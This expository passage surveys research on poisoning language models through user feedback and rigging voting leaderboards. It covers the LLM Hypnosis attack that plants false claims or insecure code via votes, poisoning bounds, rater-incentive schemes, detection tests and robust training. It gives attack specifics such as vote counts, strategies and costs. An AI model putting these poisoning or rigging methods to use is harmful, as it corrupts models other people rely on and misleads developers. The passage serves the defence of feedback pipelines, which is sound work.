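An attacker's aim is often narrower than a general preference about style. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant a false claim or a harmful habit in a model that a company retrains on votes. The user can write prompts and vote on the replies, but cannot write the replies or edit the training data. After retraining, any change affects everyone who uses the model.

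The researchers simulated the attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. In the main tests, they mixed 200 malicious votes with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback and trained the model with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses upvotes and downvotes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. They tested the model by asking it open questions and having it choose between a true and a false answer, or a safe and an unsafe one.

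| Aim of the attack | Bad option chosen from two | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 5% before, up to 65% after | The model kept its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | The model kept its original answers |
| Computer code with a security flaw | 53% after | Flawed code in 60% of solutions |

The model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would not notice the attack.

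A model that guessed between the two options would choose the bad one half the time, so a rise from 5 to 65 percent shows that the votes undermined the model's original answer, but not that it firmly believed the new one. The result for code is more worrying because the model wrote the flaw without being given it as an option. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000 examples, the model repeated the planted claim in only 16 percent of its answers to open questions.

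The attack was also much weaker with DPO, with reported effects of 11 percent in the two-option test and 5 percent on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to those with KTO, but judging by their figures, the training method matters a great deal. They did not test a commercial system, whose operator may filter votes or limit how many a user can cast.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share of the data, probably because the ordinary votes concerned other subjects. If nobody else votes on a claim, the attacker supplies all the evidence about it, and taking the median across raters would not help. Determined voters also have a large influence because most people rarely vote.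 Han and colleagues observed one heart per thousand messages, and at that rate ordinary users would leave only 100 votes on 100,000 messages.

### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many false comparisons an attacker would need to bring a trained policy within a chosen distance of the one the attacker wants. They assumed an attacker far more powerful than an ordinary user, who knows all the existing data and the training method and can produce a pair of responses that differ in any desired way.

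Let ω be the reward weights that would produce the attacker's policy, and ‖ω‖ their overall size. Reward training usually includes a penalty of strength λ on large weights. With no honest data, the attacker needs at most about

3.6 · λ · ‖ω‖²

comparisons, so a reward twice as strong takes four times as many. The factor 3.6 arises because each comparison has a limited pull on the reward. Once the reward model agrees with a comparison, repeating it has less effect.

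With N honest comparisons already in the data, the limit for single responses becomes about

3.6 · (λ · ‖ω‖² + 2N · ‖ω‖).

If ‖ω‖ is 1 and the dataset is large, this is roughly seven false comparisons for every honest one. That is the most an attacker could need, because it assumes that every honest comparison counts against the attack as strongly as possible. If the honest data already favour the attacker's policy, the attacker needs no false comparisons. In Hillel and colleagues' tests, most of the honest votes were unrelated to the planted claim, which may be why so few malicious ones were enough.

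A developer would rather know the minimum number of false comparisons an attacker needs. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound on this number for DPO, which grows with the square of the distance between the starting model and the attacker's target. They conclude that DPO resists distant targets better than RLHF does. But the formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons, so for a large dataset the bound is negative and provides no guarantee.

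### Payments when the truth is known

A developer can pay raters so that honesty is the most profitable choice, instead of changing how votes are combined. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals based on Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, which charge people for the loss their report causes others. In the example with detail and warmth, rater 1's lie causes rater 2 a loss of 0.5, so rater 1 would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

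A developer can base part of annotators' pay on their accuracy on gold questions. If raters report probabilities instead of yes or no, some payment formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the developer pays q when an answer is correct and 1 − q when it is wrong, where q is the rater's reported probability that it is correct. A rater who is 70 percent sure that the answer is correct earns 0.58 on average by reporting 70 percent, but 0.70 by reporting 100 percent.

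A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which the honest probability has the highest expected payment. One example is the Brier rule, which Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, write in a form that pays

2q − q² − (1 − q)²

if the answer is correct, and the same with q and 1 − q exchanged if it is wrong. The rater who is 70 percent sure now expects 0.58 for reporting 70 percent, 0.50 for reporting 50 percent and 0.40 for reporting 100 percent. This works only if raters cannot recognise the gold questions. Otherwise, they can answer those honestly and misreport on the rest.

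### Peer prediction

Scoring rules need a known answer, and questions of taste do not have one. *Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, uses another rater's report instead. The developer treats each report as a prediction of what a randomly chosen peer will say, and pays the rater according to how accurate it is.

Suppose the developer knows that when one rater finds an answer helpful, a peer does too 90 percent of the time, and that when one finds it unhelpful, a peer still finds it helpful 60 percent of the time. Paying raters for agreement would make dissenters lie, because even they expect most peers to say "helpful". Peer prediction converts the reports into predictions of 90 and 60 percent and scores them with the Brier rule:

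| Rater's report | Payment if the peer says "helpful" | Payment if the peer says "unhelpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.98 | −0.62 |
| Unhelpful | 0.68 | 0.28 |

A rater who finds the answer unhelpful has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.52 for saying so and 0.34 for saying "helpful". A rater who finds it helpful has an expected score of 0.82 for saying so and 0.64 for lying. So if everyone else is honest, either rater expects a higher score by being honest too.

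But if all the raters always say "helpful", each earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.78 when everyone is honest. This arrangement is stable because a rater who alone switched to "unhelpful" would earn 0.68. Kong and colleagues show how to adjust the payments for questions with two possible answers so that raters earn more by being honest than under any other stable arrangement. The developer still has to know the probabilities in advance.

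People may also not respond to the payments as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants were honest more often when they were paid a flat fee than when they received peer-prediction payments. However, the task took little effort, and nobody had told participants that honesty was a good strategy.

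Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed a version for the pairwise comparisons used in RLHF that doesn't require the developer to know the probabilities. When a rater says that response A is better than B, the developer checks two other raters' reports, one comparing a third response C with A and the other comparing C with B. The rater gains 2 if the reports place C below A and above B, loses 2 if they place C above A and below B, and gets nothing otherwise. A rater who really prefers A has reason to think that A is strong and B is weak, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If all raters ignore the responses and always pick the one on the left, the average payment is zero.

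If all the raters reverse their true preferences, they earn as much as if they had all been honest, and no payment rule can prevent this without extra information. Chen, Feng and Yu tested the payments on existing data about people's sushi and music preferences. The data did not fully meet the theory's assumptions, but raters still had a stronger incentive to be honest than to misreport.

### The Bayesian truth serum

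Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking raters for two things: their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The method pays for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the raters predicted. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

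The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own taste as evidence about other people's. Suppose raters who like gentle answers predict that 40 percent of the pool will choose "gentle", and those who like blunt answers predict 15 percent. If each rater believes their own prediction and knows what the other side predicts, they expect these scores:

| | Expected score for "gentle" | Expected score for "blunt" |
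|---|---|---|
| Rater who likes gentle answers | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| Rater who likes blunt answers | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Raters do best by telling the truth, even if they expect to be in the minority. The developer does not need to know any probabilities, but the raters do. *Collective Revelation* explains that the method assumes everyone knows how opinions are distributed in general and treats their own as a random draw. Kong and colleagues add that honesty is guaranteed to be a stable choice only with infinitely many raters. The method is also unsuitable for a thumbs-up button because it requires raters to make predictions.

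### Pools that collude or think alike

Raters who coordinate can make a false answer more common than predicted. Suppose 10 percent of honest raters prefer answers that mention a certain brand, and everyone predicts that 10 percent of the pool will choose them. If 30 percent of the pool secretly agree to choose those answers, the actual share becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37 percent. The truth serum gives the colluders' answer a score of ln(37/10), or about 1.31, and the honest majority's answer a score of ln(63/90), or about −0.36, so the developer pays the colluders more than the honest raters who disagree with them.

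Raters can also defeat the payments for comparisons by agreeing on a visible cue, such as always choosing the longer response. Length puts the responses in a consistent order, so nobody is penalized, and each rater gets the bonus whenever the third response's length falls between the other two. This happens a third of the time, so the average payment is 0.67, compared with 0.24 for honest raters who pick the better response 80 percent of the time. The proof in *Carrot and Stick* does not rule this out because it assumes that raters base their reports only on their own preferences.

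Raters who share a bias can make it profitable for others to misreport, even without conspiring. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben approve every fluent answer, while Chloe checks the facts, and her votes match theirs on 58 of 100 answers. If her pay depends on predicting their votes, she can earn more by approving whatever is fluent. Her votes would then match theirs on all 100, with less work. The payment would give the most accurate rater a reason to copy the others' mistake. Paying for correct answers to gold questions has the opposite effect, because Chloe gets more of them right than Ana and Ben do.

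Payments have little effect on someone who cares more about the outcome than the money. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that research on peer prediction assumes people care only about their payment, not about how their reports are used. An attacker who wants a chatbot to recommend a product may be willing to give up a few cents per vote. Developers usually don't pay ordinary users for votes at all, so they have no payment to adjust.

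## Detecting manipulated feedback and limiting its effect

Payments do little to deter raters who care more about the outcome than the money, so a developer also needs ways to find their votes or limit their effect. Most tests for bad feedback detect carelessness better than manipulation, and all of them sometimes flag honest people with unusual views.

### Signals of bad feedback

The simplest test uses gold questions, whose answers are already known. Suppose each rater answers 20 of them, each with two possible answers, and needs at least 14 right to pass. A rater who guesses fails 94 percent of the time. One who is right 90 percent of the time almost never fails, but one who is right 80 percent of the time fails in 9 percent of cases. The test misses anyone who answers honestly except on one subject, such as a particular company's products. Honest raters can fail if the "known" answer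 only reflects what most people prefer, such as the more detailed of two answers.

A developer can also show raters the same item twice and count contradictions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats before judging anyone. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The test catches people who click at random, but it misses a manipulator who consistently favours the same product. It can also flag honest people, who contradict themselves when they have no real opinion. For example, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

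Coordination between accounts is hard to prove because honest raters also agree. Suppose 100,000 raters judge the same 20 answers, and each independently gives the usual verdict 80 percent of the time. The probability that any two agree on all 20 is about 0.0004, but there are 5 billion pairs, so about 2.2 million match by chance. Agreement on unpopular verdicts is stronger evidence, although members of an honest minority will also share them. Timing and network addresses help too, but honest raters can also vote at the same time from one address, as when a school class tries out a comparison site.

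The last signal is a voting history that would be unlikely for an ordinary user. Chatbot Arena's own test, which *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If 20 percent of earlier voters chose the weaker model, a vote for it gets a value p of 0.2, and a vote for the stronger one gets 1. After j votes, the test calculates

M = −2 · (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_j)

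and flags the user if M is higher than chance would plausibly produce. Twenty votes for the weaker model, each with p = 0.2, give an M of 64, just above the threshold of 60. A user who chose the weaker model in only half of the 20 comparisons gets 32 and passes. An honest user who dislikes the long answers that most people prefer could also reach 64.

The paper tried the test on 25 anomalous users, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users, a true positive rate of 52 percent, and one normal user. The paper reports the rate as 90 percent, but that is roughly the share of flagged users who were anomalous, 13 of 14. Some of the anomalous users had typed "hi" 100 times, so the result is weak evidence of how well the test catches deliberate manipulators, who would take more care to look normal.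 *SciArena* (2025), a paper on a site for comparing answers about scientific literature, adopts the same test.

### When most flagged raters are honest

Even an accurate test can flag mostly honest people if manipulators are rare. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 raters manipulate their votes, and a test catches 90 percent of these manipulators but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other raters. It would flag 900 manipulators and 4,950 honest raters.

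| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest raters | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 15 percent of the flagged raters are manipulators. For that share to reach half, the test could flag at most 0.9 percent of honest raters.

Automatic exclusion would still cut the manipulators' share of the pool from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If false alarms were random, the developer would lose 5 percent of the honest raters, which would add very little noise. But false alarms tend to affect people with unusual views. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of honest raters, and the test flags 32 percent of the minority and 2 percent of everyone else, which is still 5 percent overall. Exclusion then reduces the minority's share from 10 to 7.2 percent, which moves the result by 2.8 points on a question that divides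 the minority from the majority. If everyone votes equally often, that is more than the manipulators could have moved it, which is at most 1 point.

A flag is therefore better used as a reason for a second check. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, 810 manipulators and about 250 honest raters would fail both, so 77 percent of the people who failed both would be manipulators. The mistakes will not be independent if both tests measure agreement with the majority, because an honest person with unusual tastes will probably fail both. The second check should use different evidence, such as links between accounts or trusted labels that contradict the person's votes. The developer can also calculate the result with and without the flagged votes, and if the conclusion is the same, there is no need to decide which of the flagged raters are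 manipulators.

Developers rarely know a test's error rates. Investigating a random 100 of the flagged raters would show roughly what share are manipulators. Counting the manipulators the test missed is much harder, because a random 100 of the unflagged raters would probably include none.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out raters can change results a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This may have removed errors or people with a different view, depending on how the paper defines inconsistency.

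The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of prompts, in English, from 0 to 100. They did not rate identical prompts twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

(variance of the person's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of equally large random sets of the person's ratings).

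They treat a high ratio as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. If one person gives every prompt on a theme about 80, while another gives the mild ones 10 and the extreme ones 90, the second person will probably have the higher ratio, although distinguishing mild from extreme cases is not a contradiction.

People with higher ratios also saw less harm. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter doesn't single out an identifiable group, but it disproportionately removes people with a permissive view of harm. The ratios formed a continuous range with no clear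 division between good and bad raters, and most people's ratings varied less within a theme than random sets of their ratings did.

Ghafouri and colleagues also repeatedly drew panels of five raters and took the majority verdict. The result differed from the verdict of all the raters for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. Some verdicts therefore change whichever half is removed, and removing a random half would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 percent figure, and it does not establish whether filtering improves a reward model.

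Better evidence of error comes from comparing a person's ratings of two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17 percent of 281 cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for ways to make a nuclear reactor unsafe and 0 to another. The comparison used only three pairs of prompts, but it is hard to see what stable view would explain such a gap. A developer who finds these contradictions can discard those ratings and keep the rest of the person's work. On factual questions, the developer can also use trusted labels to test the filter, because the raters it removes should be wrong more often than those it keeps.

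### Raters who answer with AI tools

Some raters use chatbots to do their work and save time. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports a similar test with 168 workers on Prolific. A classifier marked 33 percent of the summaries as AI-written, and correcting for its error rates raised the estimate to 35 percent. The classifier marked 55 percent of the summaries whose writers had copied text, but only 9 percent of the others. Both studies are from 2023 and used a task that suits chatbots, so their figures may not apply to raters today or to choices between two answers.

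*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. Among those 44, 17 had rejected submissions and 17 had blocked workers, although only five used detection software and nine reported that workers had admitted using AI. The signals researchers rely on to spot AI use are often subjective or impossible to verify, according to the survey, and a falsely accused worker can lose their pay.

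The base rate also matters when detecting AI-written answers. If 35 percent of answers are AI-written, a test with the error rates in the table above would be correct for 91 percent of the answers it flags, compared with 15 percent of the raters it flags when only 1 percent are manipulators. Nobody has shown that current detectors have error rates that low, and a rater who only clicks on the better of two answers leaves no text to analyse.

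AI-assisted raters can also pass the other tests, since a chatbot can answer factual gold questions correctly and give mostly consistent answers that match most people's. The main danger is that a developer may mistake one model's output for the judgments of many independent people. The problem is worse if the experts who supply trusted labels consult the model they are supposed to check, because their labels may then contain its mistakes.

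### How many votes it takes to move a leaderboard

The best-measured case of vote manipulation is Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. The site has collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and has released much of its voting data. A high rank there is valuable publicity for a model's developer. Two papers from January 2025 showed that users can work out which of the site's anonymous models wrote an answer. Both teams had warned the site in 2024, and both simulated manipulation on about 1.7 million past votes instead of casting fake votes on the live site.

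In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models had fewer votes, it took only 126 to 259. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Because the site chooses at random which models to compare, a manipulator would have had to start about 206,000 comparisons to cast those 3,127 votes. Limits on each user's activity can therefore make manipulation much harder.

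*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports an idealised simulation of manipulating votes to promote a favoured model. Its vote totals include every comparison, even those without that model. With 20,000 votes, manipulating only the comparisons that included the favoured model raised it by about 4 places on average. Strategies that also used votes on other models raised it by about 10, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together. In some cases, hundreds of votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

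Min and colleagues then tried three defences:

| Defence | What survived |
|---|---|
| Suspend users who vote the same way 100 times in a row | About a fifth of one simple strategy's gain |
| Flag voting histories that are unlikely for ordinary users | More than 85 percent of one strategy's gain, after it was adapted so that the test detected it only 20 percent of the time |
| Discard new votes against a model with a predicted win rate above 70 percent | A gain of 6 to 7 places for the strongest strategies, compared with about 10 without the filter |

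The last defence also discards honest votes. If 75 percent of users prefer model A to model B, it deletes the votes of the other 25 percent, so every remaining new vote favours A. The ranking then exaggerates A's lead and reacts slowly if B improves.

*Exploring and Mitigating* tested a similar check on voting histories, which flags the least likely 1 percent. Among 99,000 honest raters and 1,000 manipulators, it would by design flag about 990 honest raters, so even if it caught every manipulator, only about half of the flagged raters would be manipulators. The check worked against simulated manipulators who voted at random on other models, but not against those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores made this second group easier to detect, but also made the ranking less accurate for everyone.

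The paper concludes that a site cannot stop a well-funded manipulator who hires many people, but can make manipulation expensive. The total cost is

(accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + preparation.

Without any defences, the main cost would be preparation, at about $440. If the site rejected prompts used before, each action would cost about $2.20, and 206,000 comparisons would cost about $450,000. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and a test for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, although careful manipulation might have gone unnoticed.

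These measures make it harder to cast fake votes but do not change how much each vote counts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMArena now lists about 300 models and still uses Bradley–Terry scores. In the paper's simulations on about 100,000 published votes, fewer than 2,000 strategic votes could raise many models by two or three places. Adding ten copies of another model could raise a model by up to 15 places, though usually by 1 to 7, even if every vote was honest. No test of the voters would detect this, so a site also has to control which models enter the ranking.

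Some of this fragility exists without any manipulation. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing 3 of 57,477 votes, or adding 9, could change the top model if the most influential votes were chosen. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of votes could change the top rankings. Such small changes can alter the top rankings only if the leading models are practically tied.

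A site that ranks models can reduce the reward for manipulation by reporting ties when the votes don't clearly separate the models. The method in *Chatbot Arena* gives each model a rank of 1 plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing the ranking took about 13 times as many actions on average when they required the confidence intervals to be clearly separate. But these intervals measure only sampling noise and do not get wider when votes are fake.

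### Limiting influence without identifying manipulators

A developer can also limit each rater's influence without deciding who is honest. Suppose 999 raters cast two votes each and one casts 200, which is 9 percent of the total. If the developer counts at most five votes from anyone, that rater's share falls to 0.25 percent. If all raters have equal weight, manipulators who make up 1 percent of the pool can change a result reported as a percentage by at most 1 percentage point.

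But someone who opens 40 accounts and casts five votes from each has 200 votes again, so a cap works only if the developer can verify identities. A cap also gives little protection on subjects where hardly anyone else votes, as with the single user's false claims in *LLM Hypnosis*. For those subjects, the developer can require votes from a minimum number of different people before training on any of the votes.

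Taking the median limits the effect of extreme scores, and so does *trimming*, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Suppose eight honest raters score an answer 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and two manipulators give it 10. The average rises from 5.75 to 6.6. Dropping the two highest and two lowest scores brings it down to 6.17, and the median stays at 6.

The median stays within the range of honest scores as long as manipulators are less than half of the pool, but it can move a long way within that range. If manipulators make up 40 percent of the pool and all give the top score, the median is at the honest raters' 83rd percentile. When raters choose between two answers, the median is the majority verdict. If 60 percent of honest raters prefer answer A, manipulators can reverse the verdict once they exceed 17 percent of the pool.

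Trimming limits the effect of manipulators as long as their share of the scores is no larger than the share removed from each end. It does not suit yes-or-no votes. If 60 of 100 raters vote yes, dropping the 20 highest and 20 lowest votes leaves 40 yes and 20 no, which raises the yes share from 60 to 67 percent. With scores, both methods also reduce the influence of honest raters with strong minority views.

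### R3M: a correction for each comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, designed a method for training called R3M. It gives each comparison its own error term δ, so the probability that the recorded winner beats the loser becomes

sigmoid(r_w − r_l + δ),

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the winner and the loser. A large δ lets the reward model treat a label as a mistake instead of changing its rewards to fit it. To keep most of the error terms at zero, training adds a penalty λ · |δ| to the loss for each comparison. For given rewards, the best value is

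δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − (r_w − r_l), 0).

With λ = 0.5, δ is zero whenever the reward model agrees with the label. When it disagrees, δ exactly cancels the difference in rewards.

This effectively caps how much one comparison can influence training. In ordinary training, a label's influence on the rewards equals the probability the model assigns to the opposite result, so a label the model considers 5 percent likely has an influence of 0.95. R3M limits that influence to λ, which is 0.5 in this example. A label the model considers 60 percent likely has an influence of 0.4 under either method. A false label therefore loses some, but not all, of its influence.

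Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most proportional to

(4s + C · d) / n,

where s is the number of corrupted comparisons, n the total number of comparisons, d the number of rewards to learn and C a constant. This limit shrinks to zero with more data only if corrupted labels become an ever smaller share of the total. For example, 100 corrupted labels in 10,000 comparisons could grow to 1,000 in a million, but not to a constant 1 percent. The proof also uses a penalty equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula above, which makes every δ zero. The guarantee therefore applies equally to ordinary Bradley–Terry training and does not show that R3M tolerates more corruption.

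The experiments give better evidence of an advantage. Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on three kinds of faulty comparison, each at three levels. R3M had the higher average score in 26 of 27 tests, though the gap was often smaller than the variation between runs. On a scale where training with the true reward scores 1, R3M reached 0.65 on one task with very noisy labels, compared with 0.36 for ordinary training. When the researchers reversed many of the clearest comparisons, both methods failed, R3M scoring 0.16 to 0.26 and ordinary training 0.08 to 0.21. R3M also improved DPO for a 7-billion-parameter language model, according to an AI judge.

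| Method | Corruption it tolerates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each rater | A 1 percent share of manipulators moves a percentage by at most 1 point | Extra accounts, and subjects with few voters |
| Median | Less than half of the pool, though the result can move within the honest range | Close votes between two answers |
| Trimming | Up to the share removed from each end | Yes-or-no votes, and honest extreme views |
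| R3M | Scattered errors that are a small share of the comparisons | Many reversed labels, especially on clear comparisons |

### When most raters share the bias

None of these methods corrects a bias that most raters share, because they all treat disagreement with the majority as the likely error. In the earlier example, 80 percent of raters prefer a flattering false answer to a dry true one. Equal weights leave that share unchanged, and the median is a vote for the false answer. R3M with λ = 0.5 makes the bias worse by reducing the influence of the 20 percent who chose the true answer, which raises the false answer's lead in the reward model from 1.39 to 1.95. The majority's preferred answer would gain the same amount if the 20 percent had a legitimate minority taste.

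Trusted labels reveal errors whether raters were mistaken or dishonest. *Chatbot Arena* describes a check in which experts, who were graduate students, fact-checked the answers in a sample of comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each. The site's users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the older GPT-3.5-Turbo 76 percent of the time, while the two experts preferred it 83 and 89 percent of the time. Against Llama 2, users preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81 percent of the time and the experts 87 and 89 percent. Random mistakes would also have reduced GPT-4-Turbo's lead, but the paper reports that users sometimes overlooked factual errors. Removing users with unusual voting histories would not have closed the gap between users and experts, because ordinary voters caused it.

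A random audit can still miss manipulation aimed at a narrow subject. The developer can check more answers on subjects where manipulation would be profitable, such as products and share prices, and weight the results to account for the uneven sampling.
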